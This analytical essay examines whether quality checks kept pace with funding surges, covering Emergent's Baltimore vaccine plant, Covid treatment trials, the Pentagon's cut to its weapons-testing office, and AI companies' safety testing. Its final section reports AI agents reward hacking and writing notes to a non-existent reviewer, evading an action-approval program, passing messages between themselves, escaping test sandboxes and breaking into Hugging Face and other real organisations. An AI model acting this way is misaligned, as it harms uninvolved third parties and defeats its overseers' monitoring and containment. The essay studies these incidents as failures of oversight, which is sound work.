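Emergent BioSolutions, a Maryland company known for its anthrax vaccine, made the main ingredient of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. In 2012 the government had chosen Bayview as one of its reserve factories for a pandemic and promised $163 million over eight years. The plant then received only four small government orders. Dino Muzzin, Emergent's head of manufacturing, told the trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing that it had therefore "never kept the full staff" for commercial production. The universities with new biodefence laboratories had also had too little work to support their buildings.

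In May 2020 Warp Speed gave Emergent a $628 million contract covering Bayview and two other plants. Most of the money was a fee for reserving space, about $27 million a month, owed whether or not Emergent made any vaccine. Bayview had about 100 workers and needed at least 400. Emergent offered signing bonuses and help with relocation, but its competitors were hiring too. That summer Emergent told the government that most of its temporary workers had little or no experience in pharmaceuticals. Other manufacturers also struggled to find staff. GAO reports that Warp Speed asked for 16 Defense Department staff to do quality control at two vaccine plants until the plants could hire their own.

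Emergent had several warnings about its Bayview plant. FDA inspectors found untrained employees there in April 2020, and in June the agency said the plant was not ready for commercial production. A Warp Speed adviser also called Emergent's staffing plans inadequate that June, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis's *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021).

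The company's own managers agreed in private. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by Democratic congressional staff for the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, includes their emails. The staff had a political interest in criticising a contract awarded under President Trump, but the emails are hard to dismiss. In June the executive in charge of manufacturing wrote that "room to improve is a huge understatement", and that he had been warning senior colleagues about the quality systems for a few years. In September Bayview's senior director of quality wrote, "Our risk is high!" In November an outside consultant told the company "very loudly" that some of its work broke federal manufacturing rules. The plant's senior director of quality changed twice between August 2020 and April 2021.

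Microbes contaminated several batches in late 2020, which AstraZeneca's experts blamed partly on poor cleaning. In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson's tests showed that a batch of its vaccine, enough for up to 15 million doses, contained the virus used in AstraZeneca's. Emergent thought ingredients for one vaccine had probably touched waste from the other in a shared area.

The FDA inspected the plant in April and made nine criticisms. Its inspection report, which the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis released, draws heavily on security footage. Workers had dragged unsealed bags of waste from one vaccine past raw materials for the other. One worker had entered the production areas of both vaccines on 19 different days and recorded only one shower. The machines for decontaminating waste were too few and too small, and the second vaccine had been brought in without anyone checking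 whether the building could handle the waste.

| What happened to Bayview's output | Doses (million) |
|---|---|
| Released after further testing | 180 |
| Destroyed because of quality failures in late 2020 and early 2021 | 240 |
| Expired in quarantine | 60 |
| Abandoned or rejected between August 2021 and February 2022 | 90 |
| Made in the same period and condemned later | 135 |

The last figure, a total loss of 525 million doses, comes from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis's *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) and is about three-quarters of everything in the table. These doses are estimates of what the bulk ingredient would have yielded, including batches that workers abandoned partway through, so most never existed as filled vials.

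The government ended AstraZeneca production at Bayview for good and halted Johnson & Johnson production in April 2021. Before restarting, Emergent BioSolutions had to clean and repair the plant and retrain its staff. In *Emergent Manufacturing Operations Baltimore, LLC’s Initial Response to the Form FDA 483* (2021), Emergent also promised to have independent experts watch critical work and certify every batch. The FDA allowed production to resume in late July, although it still had five concerns. Six of the next 15 batches were abandoned by Emergent or rejected by Johnson & Johnson, and the rest were later condemned. The government cancelled the contract in November 2021, after paying $330 million.

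### Growth, haste or a bad plant?

Bayview had quality problems before the funding surge, but the surge made their consequences much worse. Emergent itself told the FDA that the "sudden scale-up" to two vaccines had strained its equipment as the plant "operated at full capacity for the first time". This strain, the inexperienced recruits and the overloaded waste system are together the clearest evidence in any of the historical cases that rapid growth damaged a compulsory check.

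The deadline also did damage. Robert Kramer, Emergent's chief executive, told Congress that the company had been asked to do in months what usually takes one to two years, as Eglovitch reported in *Legislators blast Emergent officials at House hearing* (2021). Kramer had an interest in blaming the schedule. More time would probably have let the company train its recruits, so the effects of growth and haste are hard to separate. But neither made failure inevitable. Johnson & Johnson said it saw more rejected batches at Emergent than it normally did, and AstraZeneca said that such high turnover of quality managers was uncommon at its other contract manufacturers.

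The FDA's leniency let the problems continue. Its inspectors found that the plant did not meet its standards in September 2020 and again in February 2021, but the agency did not stop production. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, later said "Shame on us" for assuming that an experienced company would manage. Emergent also made the inspectors' job harder. About an hour before their February tour, employees removed yellow tags marking two containers as having a possible quality problem, then put the tags back that evening.

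The final checks worked. Johnson & Johnson's testing caught the contaminated batch before anyone put it into vials, and Bayview could not supply the US market without the FDA's permission. The contaminated batch therefore did not reach patients, but the failure cost money and delayed vaccines that other countries badly needed.

### Trials of treatments

Research on Covid treatments also expanded very fast, with much poorer results. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock, two FDA officials, reviewed the trials in *Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials* (2021). They found that only about one in twenty trial arms (groups of patients who receive a particular treatment) belonged to a trial that assigned patients at random and had enough of them to inform decisions.

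Britain's RECOVERY trial avoided this problem. Oxford University researchers enrolled the first patient in March 2020. Doctors entered a few details online, and a computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care or to usual care plus one of several drugs. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive 28 days later. In June the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. In that comparison, which involved 176 hospitals, 22.9% of the 2,104 patients assigned to dexamethasone died, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received usual care alone. Among patients on ventilators, the death rate was 29.3% with dexamethasone and 41.4% with usual care alone.

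To have an 80% chance of detecting the overall fall from 25.7% to 22.9%, a trial with two equal groups needs about 3,700 patients in each. A trial with 100 in each would miss the effect more than nine times in ten. Thirty-seven trials of that size would use as many patients as the large one, but if they tested different drugs or measured different outcomes, nobody could combine their results to detect the effect.

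RECOVERY began with a grant of only about £2 million. It relied on the National Health Service's existing research nurses and patient records. Britain's chief medical officers also urged doctors to enrol patients in a few national trials instead of giving them unproven drugs outside a trial. American hospitals had many capable researchers, but no one had the job of coordinating them in the same way.

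### Why some checks held

Vaccine makers knew what evidence they needed and could not sell their products without it. Those running treatment trials needed permission to give patients the drug, but did not have to show that their trials were large enough to answer the questions they posed. *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States* argues that the FDA gave makers of tests for the virus free rein through emergency authorisations, but required vaccine makers to meet strict trial criteria first. The FDA could therefore be strict or lax in the same emergency, depending on the rules it applied.

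Federal manufacturing standards applied at Bayview from the start, but rules and a regulator were not enough. The plant lacked staff who knew how to meet the standards, and the FDA let it continue without them. The vaccine trials and RECOVERY, by contrast, started with experienced staff. The government also paid for reserved space at Bayview instead of usable vaccine, while it paid Pfizer only after the company delivered a working product. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* likewise credits Warp Speed's success mainly to organisation, and argues that money and technology mattered only once the government had changed incentives and coordinated the work.

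The vaccine trials also benefited from luck. Covid was spreading so widely that enough volunteers fell ill within months to test the vaccines, and the first two worked so well that the decision to authorize them was easy. A vaccine with an efficacy of 48% in October 2020 would have put far more pressure on the FDA to relax its rules. The successful trials show that checking can keep up with a funding surge, but not how the system would have handled a borderline result.

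Warp Speed left little in place for the next emergency. *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticises the programme for being temporary and limited to Covid. Emergent and the government ended their reserve-factory agreement early. Emergent's Bayview plant later passed an FDA inspection with no action required, according to citybiz's *Emergent BioSolutions Receives NAI Status for Baltimore Bayview Manufacturing Facility*. The plant could therefore meet the standards when it had more time. Muzzin wants the government to pay for trained staff between emergencies, a policy that would also benefit Emergent.

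## The Pentagon's autonomous weapons budget and its testing office, 2023 to 2026

The US Department of Defense wants to buy far more autonomous weapons. These are drones, boats and vehicles whose software can steer them, and sometimes find and attack targets, without a person controlling every move. The group that leads this work had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the department asked for up to $54.6 billion for it in fiscal 2027. The department cut most of the staff of the office that independently oversees weapons testing about a year before that request, so growth in the group's budget cannot have caused the cut.

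### From Replicator to a $54.6 billion request

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon planned to spend about $500 million a year on it. By the deadline it reportedly had only hundreds of systems, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group later took over the work.

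The 2027 request would multiply the group's budget by about 240. Total spending on autonomous weapons would grow by a smaller factor, because the group was new and had less money than Replicator, and because the armed services also buy drones from their own budgets. Still, the request is more than five times what the Missile Defense Agency requested in its regular fiscal 2026 budget.

Only about $1 billion of the request is in the regular defence budget. The other $53.6 billion or so depends on reconciliation, the procedure that has also paid for most of Golden Dome. In June 2026 Senate appropriators were doubtful about another defence reconciliation bill, according to Novelly's *‘A terrible risk’* (2026). That month the Pentagon indicated that it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone spending if the bill failed, as Smith reported in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting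 Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (2026). In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026).

By November the bill looked very unlikely to pass. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Rogers thought a smaller bill might still pass, but only to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. Senate appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation requests into the regular budget. Drones were among their priorities but would share that money with Golden Dome, munitions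 and other programmes, and both chambers still had to agree.

In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee argued that progress on drones and its other priorities needs steady, predictable funding increases, and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve it. Freeman and Van Reenen drew much the same lesson from the doubling of the medical research budget. The funding surge in autonomous weapons is still mostly a request, so it could not yet have overloaded the testers with new work.

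### Why Congress wanted an independent tester

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after weapons had failed in ways that realistic tests should have revealed. In Vietnam, soldiers had received M16 rifles that jammed in combat. In 1982, the Army had also begun buying the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun meant to protect armoured units from helicopters and jets, despite poor test results. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in 1985, after more realistic trials that the new office assessed. The programme had cost about $1.8 billion by then.

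Lawmakers believed the military was withholding information from both Congress and the Defense Department about how well its most expensive weapons worked, according to CBS News. The Senate approved the new testing office by 91 votes to 5. It reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations, which run most of the tests that the operational test office oversees. The office approves the services' plans for testing major weapons, watches some of the tests, and judges whether the results show that a weapon works in combat conditions. By law, a major weapon needs the office's assessment before it can go into full production. Cutting the office's staff weakens this outside check on whether the services test their weapons hard enough and describe the results fairly, though it doesn't directly cancel any tests.

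### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the testing office to stop any work the law did not require and to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He also ended the contracts for outside staff within seven days. An internal review had found "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the change would return the office to its legal purpose and place more trust in the armed services.

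Hegseth expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. That is about half of one per cent of the 2027 request for the autonomous warfare group, so a lack of money does not explain the cut. Albon's *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) cites sources who said the office's plan to oversee the testing of Golden Dome had helped to trigger it. If they were right, the office lost staff partly because it was trying to do its job on a very large new programme. But the sources were anonymous, and the Pentagon was cutting civilian posts everywhere. It eliminated about 78,000 in 2025, or 10% of the total, according to Noury's *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (2026). The test office's cut was several times deeper.

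GAO audited the reorganisation in the first half of 2026. The table in its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the office's authorised civilian posts; we added the totals.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
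| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office regained 15 posts, most of which went to the space and cyber teams. The land team still had only about a quarter of its former posts in January 2026.

Other accounts put the starting figure much higher. GAO's briefing slides list 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. CBS News reported 118 civilian employees, while a defence official told DefenseScoop there were 82, plus 12 military staff. Some of these figures count posts and others count people, and some may include staff on loan from the armed services.

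According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the reorganisation abolished a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The table has no row for this directorate, which probably explains the gap of 37 posts between GAO's two figures. If so, the office lost the team that planned how to test new kinds of technology just as the Pentagon was preparing to buy autonomous weapons in bulk.

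### How much work each post carries

The office also shortened its oversight list, which names the programmes whose testing it follows. The list had between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. In July 2025, for example, it dropped a chemical weapons detector because its design was stable and no big upgrades remained.

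Dividing programmes by posts gives a rough measure of workload.

| | Programmes | Civilian posts | Programmes per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut, all authorised posts | 265 | 126 | 2.1 |
| Before the cut, posts in GAO's table | 265 | 89 | 3.0 |
| June 2025 | 173 | 30 | 5.8 |
| January 2026 | 173 | 45 | 3.8 |

By January 2026 each post covered between 29% and 83% more programmes than before, depending on the starting figure. For staff who follow individual programmes, the increase was probably closer to 29% if the posts missing from GAO's table mostly belonged to a policy team. The June ratio may be too low because it uses the end-of-September count of 173 programmes, and the office may still have been trimming its list in June. If the list still had 265 programmes, each of the 30 posts would have covered nearly nine.

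The measure has other weaknesses. It counts posts, some of them administrative or vacant, and leaves out military staff. It counts a submarine and a radio as equal amounts of work. Programmes that left the list may have needed little attention anyway, in which case the remaining ones are harder on average. The measure also leaves out contractors. The office relied on the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, for technical analysis and for its archive of test data. When the contract stopped, staff could not access the data for about two months.

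If the office had kept its shorter list but returned to its old ratio, it would have needed between 58 and 82 civilian posts in January 2026 instead of 45. That is a small number in a department that employs hundreds of thousands of civilians. However, GAO found that the office had lost expertise as well as staff. The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, said they had been given more programmes, work in unfamiliar fields, or both. They reported gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and is one of the main threats to drones.

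### A risk, so far without a known defect

The action officers told GAO that the cuts made troops more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a defect the old office would have caught. It also acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's work.

The operational test office missed at least one check for lack of staff. In August 2025, military testers assessed the cyber defences of the Pentagon's cloud-based office software without the office as an independent observer. The office could not watch "due to staffing shortages", according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), and planned to read the testers' report instead.

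The office's statistics for the year do not establish whether the quality of testing fell. It approved 87 test plans and published 43 reports. It judged 16 of 26 sets of tests adequate, about the same share as in the previous nine years. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could assess, it found four effective, or 36%, compared with 53% over those nine years. With so small a sample, a result of four or fewer would occur about one time in five even if the true rate were still 53%. The figures also mostly cover the office before Hegseth's order, which came eight months into the fiscal year.

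In 10 of its 28 evaluations of individual systems, the testing office could not fully judge performance because early fielding and early tests had not produced enough data. It also listed a lack of operational testing before early fielding among the reasons some tests were inadequate. More staff at the office would not have produced the missing data without more testing.

### The fast-track programmes

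Many new weapons now reach the military through the middle tier of acquisition, a route that skips some normal steps to deliver a prototype or first batch sooner. In February 2026 the operational test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programmes, or 14%. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them.

The staff cut is only part of the explanation, because the law does not explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track programmes. Action officers worried that the services might choose this route partly to avoid operational testing and live-fire testing, in which testers fire real weapons to see what damage a system inflicts or survives. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of fast-track programmes. Missile defence had a similar exemption after 2002, but the defense secretary granted it openly and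 to a single agency.

Cheap drones could also escape the office's oversight because one criterion for inclusion on its list is whether a programme costs enough to count as major. A programme for small drones might fall below that threshold even if thousands of them share the same software. The office can still add a programme that provides a critical capability or is of strong interest to Congress or the department. A drone programme could qualify on those grounds, but someone would need the time to oversee it.

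### What autonomous weapons need from testers

Testers of autonomous drones need to know whether a drone recognises the right target through smoke or camouflage, what it does when an enemy jams its radio or satellite navigation, and how it behaves when it loses contact with its operator. They also have to fly several drones together, since drones that work well alone may interfere with one another. They need to repeat some of these tests after each important software update.

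To be 95% sure that a drone attacks the wrong object in fewer than 1% of missions, testers would need to run 299 missions in a row without that mistake, because a drone with an error rate of exactly 1% would still have about a 5% chance of getting through that many. Those missions would cover only one mix of conditions and one version of the software. Testing in snow, in a city and under jamming would take more missions, although testers could use some results from one setting to estimate performance in another.

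Autonomous weapons can be easier to test in large numbers than missile interceptors, because a small drone may be cheap enough for testers to fly hundreds and crash some of them. More money could therefore pay for many more trials, but testers would also need places to run them and people who can interpret the results, and the operational test office reports shortages of both.

In its review of *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E called for ranges where testers can safely operate many unmanned systems at once, with reserved radio frequencies and instruments that record the effect on a mission. The ranges also need regularly updated stand-ins for enemy drones, more and better jammers, and mobile equipment that records radio signals during a test so that analysts can work out why a drone lost its way. The Navy lacks the approved stand-ins for swarms of enemy drones and boats that it needs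 to test laser defences on its ships.

Simulation can supply some of the missing trials. The office wants a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems, where engineers would connect a weapon's real computer or software to a simulated battlefield. Testers could then run thousands of missions without using up drones. But, as in missile defence, the simulation would need data from real flights.

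Some of the work is specific to the sensors involved. The office's countermeasures centre showed that it could imitate an enemy laser attack on an Army autonomous vehicle. The vehicle navigates with lidar, a sensor that maps the surroundings with laser light, so an enemy with a suitable laser might confuse it. A tester has to understand both the sensor and the enemy's likely tactics to think of such a trial.

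The Pentagon's testing office says that measuring the performance and risk of AI systems requires more expertise in software integration and data analysis, and that the Pentagon needs more trained staff to act as hostile hackers. The office did not know the full extent of the shortage, and planned to study how recent cuts had affected the department's testing workforce. It is also building AI tools that summarise intelligence about enemy weapons, which may reduce how much its staff have to read.

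A trial in Alaska in June 2025 gives some idea of why jamming matters. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, had companies try to hit targets with drones while testers tried to jam the drones' signals. Defense News, in *Jammed and confused*, described the trial as a lesson in the pitfalls of fielding American drones, though it also called it an incomplete snapshot. Officials from the unit said the event had also shown how hard it is to move fast in a divided bureaucracy. Trials exist to find trouble before soldiers depend on the equipment, so trouble in a trial is not evidence of weak testing. This one does not show whether anyone would insist on a similar trial for a drone that the Pentagon was in a hurry to buy.

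### The case for speed

Hegseth openly described the trade in a speech at the National War College in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the risk that the Pentagon buys something that does not work well. Operational risk, in this argument, is the danger to troops who have to fight with old weapons, or too few, while better ones are still in development.

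The argument has force. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major weapons programmes were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. The increase came after a reform meant to speed up delivery. Drone technology changes far faster than that, so a drone that passes every test after 12 years may be useless. The Senate Appropriations Committee also complained that the forces were slow to buy new technology and to learn from current wars.

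Speed is also easier to justify for a cheap drone than for a warship. Commanders can send a small batch of drones to one unit, learn from their failures and replace them a few months later. This is a form of testing if somebody collects the results. Speed is much riskier if the Pentagon practices concurrency, buying tens of thousands of drones before learning from the first batch. An autonomous weapon may also kill the wrong people when it fails, so it should be tested under realistic conditions before units start using it.

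The test office was probably not a main cause of the delays. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) acknowledges that programmes often blame their lateness on problems found in testing, but it calls testing the "canary in the coal mine". Many programmes start with unrealistic plans, which testing exposes. Without the tester, the services would discover design faults later, when they cost more to repair. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the cuts might slow programmes down as well as tempt the services to take shortcuts.

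GAO recommended testing earlier and more often. Companies that are quick to develop complex products build a basic version, test it with users, improve it and test it again. GAO wanted the Pentagon to do the same, with testers helping to plan a programme from the start. It also recommended using digital twins, detailed computer models that engineers update to match the real product. Developers and operational testers would share data, which could shorten the final round of tests. GAO found that the rules for software programmes and urgent purchases already included some of these practices, but the rules for major weapons and fast-track programmes, which account for most of the spending, largely did not.

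The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The operational test office holds similar views and wants to remove most of the barriers between the contractor's tests, the developers' tests and its own. This could make testing faster and better, but it means more work for the office's staff in the early years of a programme, when there are more design choices to follow and more meetings to attend. The cut makes that work harder to do. Testers who work closely with developers also need enough standing to disagree with them. The reorganisation abolished the office's senior deputy directors, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals, and gave their roles to more junior staff.

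### An order, an exemption and a surge that may come

The drop in testing capacity has an unusually clear cause, because on a known date Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to a stated number. The office did not lose its testers to other employers, and its workload did not outgrow a stable staff. The biodefence inspectors of the 2000s also lost part of their budget while the laboratories multiplied, but their numbers stayed fairly steady. The weak coverage of fast-track programmes also stems from a gap in the law that predates the order. The two causes are linked, since Hegseth defends both the smaller office and faster buying as ways to get weapons to troops sooner.

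The money could still make things worse. If Congress grants a large part of the $54.6 billion, the Pentagon will have many more autonomous systems to test, and drone companies will want to hire the kinds of software engineers and test specialists the office lacks. The office would have about half the posts listed in GAO's table for May 2025 to handle the extra work. If Congress refuses, the effect is harder to predict. Drone spending might grow slowly enough for testers to catch up, or the Pentagon might protect that spending by cutting other weapons, as it suggested in June.

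Congress has tried to limit the damage. Section 904 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the testing office to do its legal duties, including money for outside research centres. Lawmakers also told the office to report within 60 days on how the cuts had affected testing, but it had not done so by May 2026. In June it was still analysing its workforce and workload.

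On 30 July 2026 the testing office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has republished the reports. POGO noted that anyone who knew the files' address could still find them on the website in mid-August. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded the reports' return (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). In their letter, which Senator Warren's office (2026) released, the two Democrats also asked for the study behind the cut to 30 posts and said that the Pentagon had not yet carried out any of GAO's 13 recommendations on earlier testing.

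## Safety testing inside AI companies as their revenue grew

The Pentagon cut its test office before Congress had approved most of the money for autonomous weapons, whereas companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) already have the money. Two of these companies, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test their own models before release and largely decide for themselves how much testing is enough. In 2026, both discovered that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had broken into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests.

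### Money, computing and testing time

Anthropic's revenue grew from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, according to notes on an interview with its chief executive, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. By comparison, NASA's budget roughly doubled in each of its two years of fastest growth. *Two Anthropics* puts the company's valuation at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. OpenAI was worth about $300 billion in spring 2025, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

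The companies' researchers have also become heavy users of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks mostly on their own. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day to run agents, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The median figure comes to about $150,000 over a working year. Each researcher was also running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. More experiments usually mean more models and training runs to check.

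Anthropic has said much less about the people who test its models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) are long accounts of its testing problems, but neither gives the number of testers, the cost of testing or the time spent on each model. AI companies publish system cards, which report a model's test results and safeguards at release. These can run to hundreds of pages without including how many people tested the model or for how long. Amodei has conceded, in an essay quoted in Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

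The best-known evidence on testing time is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate o3, then its newest model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. People involved in the work described less thorough tests and too few resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. They said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, and one tester called the approach "reckless".

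They had two complaints. First, OpenAI had promised to test whether fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on specialist material, for example in biology, could make it more dangerous. It had reportedly done this only with older, weaker models. Second, testers often examined a checkpoint, an intermediate version that developers went on changing before release.

OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no agreed standard required fine-tuning tests. In The Decoder's account, the company did not dispute that testing took days.

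Testers could reuse methods they had developed for GPT-4, so a shorter test was not necessarily weaker, but they would have had to work about 26 times as fast to fit six months of work into a week. The sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. If they were right, the main cause was competition, which limited the time for testing. A company worth $300 billion could have afforded more testers, so it probably lacked the resources they described because it chose to spend its money elsewhere.

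### Checking the tasks that models train on

The clearest evidence that growth overwhelmed quality control comes from an earlier stage, the checking of tasks used to train models. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a scoring program rewards its successes. Each task, with its tools and scoring, is called an environment. If a model can get a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, training rewards the cheating and may teach the model to cheat elsewhere.

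Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat until late in training, and afterward it began building tools to catch such problems. The tools grew from a handful of automatic classifiers into an automated review of every training environment. In February 2026, staff noticed that a new model, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. It had apparently learned to do this in environments that did have one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version.

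By spring, Anthropic was producing environments "faster than our systems could vet them". The software could flag suspicious environments, but a person had to decide whether each one was flawed, and the flaws accumulated faster than staff could fix them. The company also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide what it is doing.

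In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software behind them and told each environment's owners to test and repair it. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It reinstated them only once they were fixed.

This is what the capacity model predicts. The work grew faster than the number of people reviewing it, which is enough to explain the backlog without a deadline, exemption or staff cut. Anthropic does not say that money caused the growth in environments, though a poorer company could hardly have produced so many. Anthropic stopped production until the checks caught up, which the missile defence agency and the Emergent vaccine plant did not do in time. But reviewers later dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed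 in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not report how many environments or reviewers it has, so outsiders cannot calculate whether each environment now gets more attention.

To see how much such flaws matter, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, then put it in simulated cybersecurity tests where another AI model simulated the outside world. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated companies. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in these tests. In a separate trial on a hard mathematical task, the specially trained model tried to get around the program that approves its actions in 38% of sessions with one prompt and 86% with a more aggressive one, according to Ball. Before the extra training, the same model did so in 0% and 2%. The experiment shows that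 bad environments can produce a dangerous model, but because it used a high concentration of them, it does not measure how much harm a few undetected ones do in ordinary training.

### Tests that reached real companies

Companies test hacking ability because a model that is good at it could help criminals. In a typical test, the model must break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Testers switch off the safeguards that stop the public version from hacking, to measure what the model can do without them. The main protection is then the sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off from everything else.

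OpenAI let agents in its sandbox use an internal server that stored software packages, because they sometimes needed to install software. Many tests shared the same login, and the server had security flaws that nobody knew about. Some tasks were impossible to complete as set, which gave the agents a reason to look for other ways to succeed. They used the server to leave each other messages and eventually to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to their tests.

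OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the message board |
| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
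| 5 July | A failure of the package server, which agents had taken over | OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity linked to the same kind of test | OpenAI connected it with the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

Agents were on the internet again by 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm for another 11 days. Hugging Face noticed first. It announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. The discovery came nearly eight weeks after the first warning in the table. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", and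 says that the leaders responsible had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

OpenAI then disabled the test, removed the package server from that research environment and required stronger isolation. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. Its longer-term plan covers containment, monitoring, model behaviour and incident handling. But *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

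Anthropic's fault was simpler. A partner company, Irregular, ran some of Anthropic's tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the test machines connected to the internet. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In six test runs, it searched for its target, found real organisations instead and broke into the systems of three of them.

Nobody noticed the break-ins at the time, and the earliest dated from April. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching the records of 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found all three break-ins. Neither of the two victims it could reach had noticed anything.

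Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks suspicious actions, ends the test and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to check the internet connection before every evaluation and to have the model probe the sandbox for weaknesses. It asks them to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. These steps make testing safer, but each test now takes more preparation, so the same number of testers may complete fewer tests.

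Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in, but less severe, have happened across the industry. He urged every frontier company to act as if that break-in had been its own.

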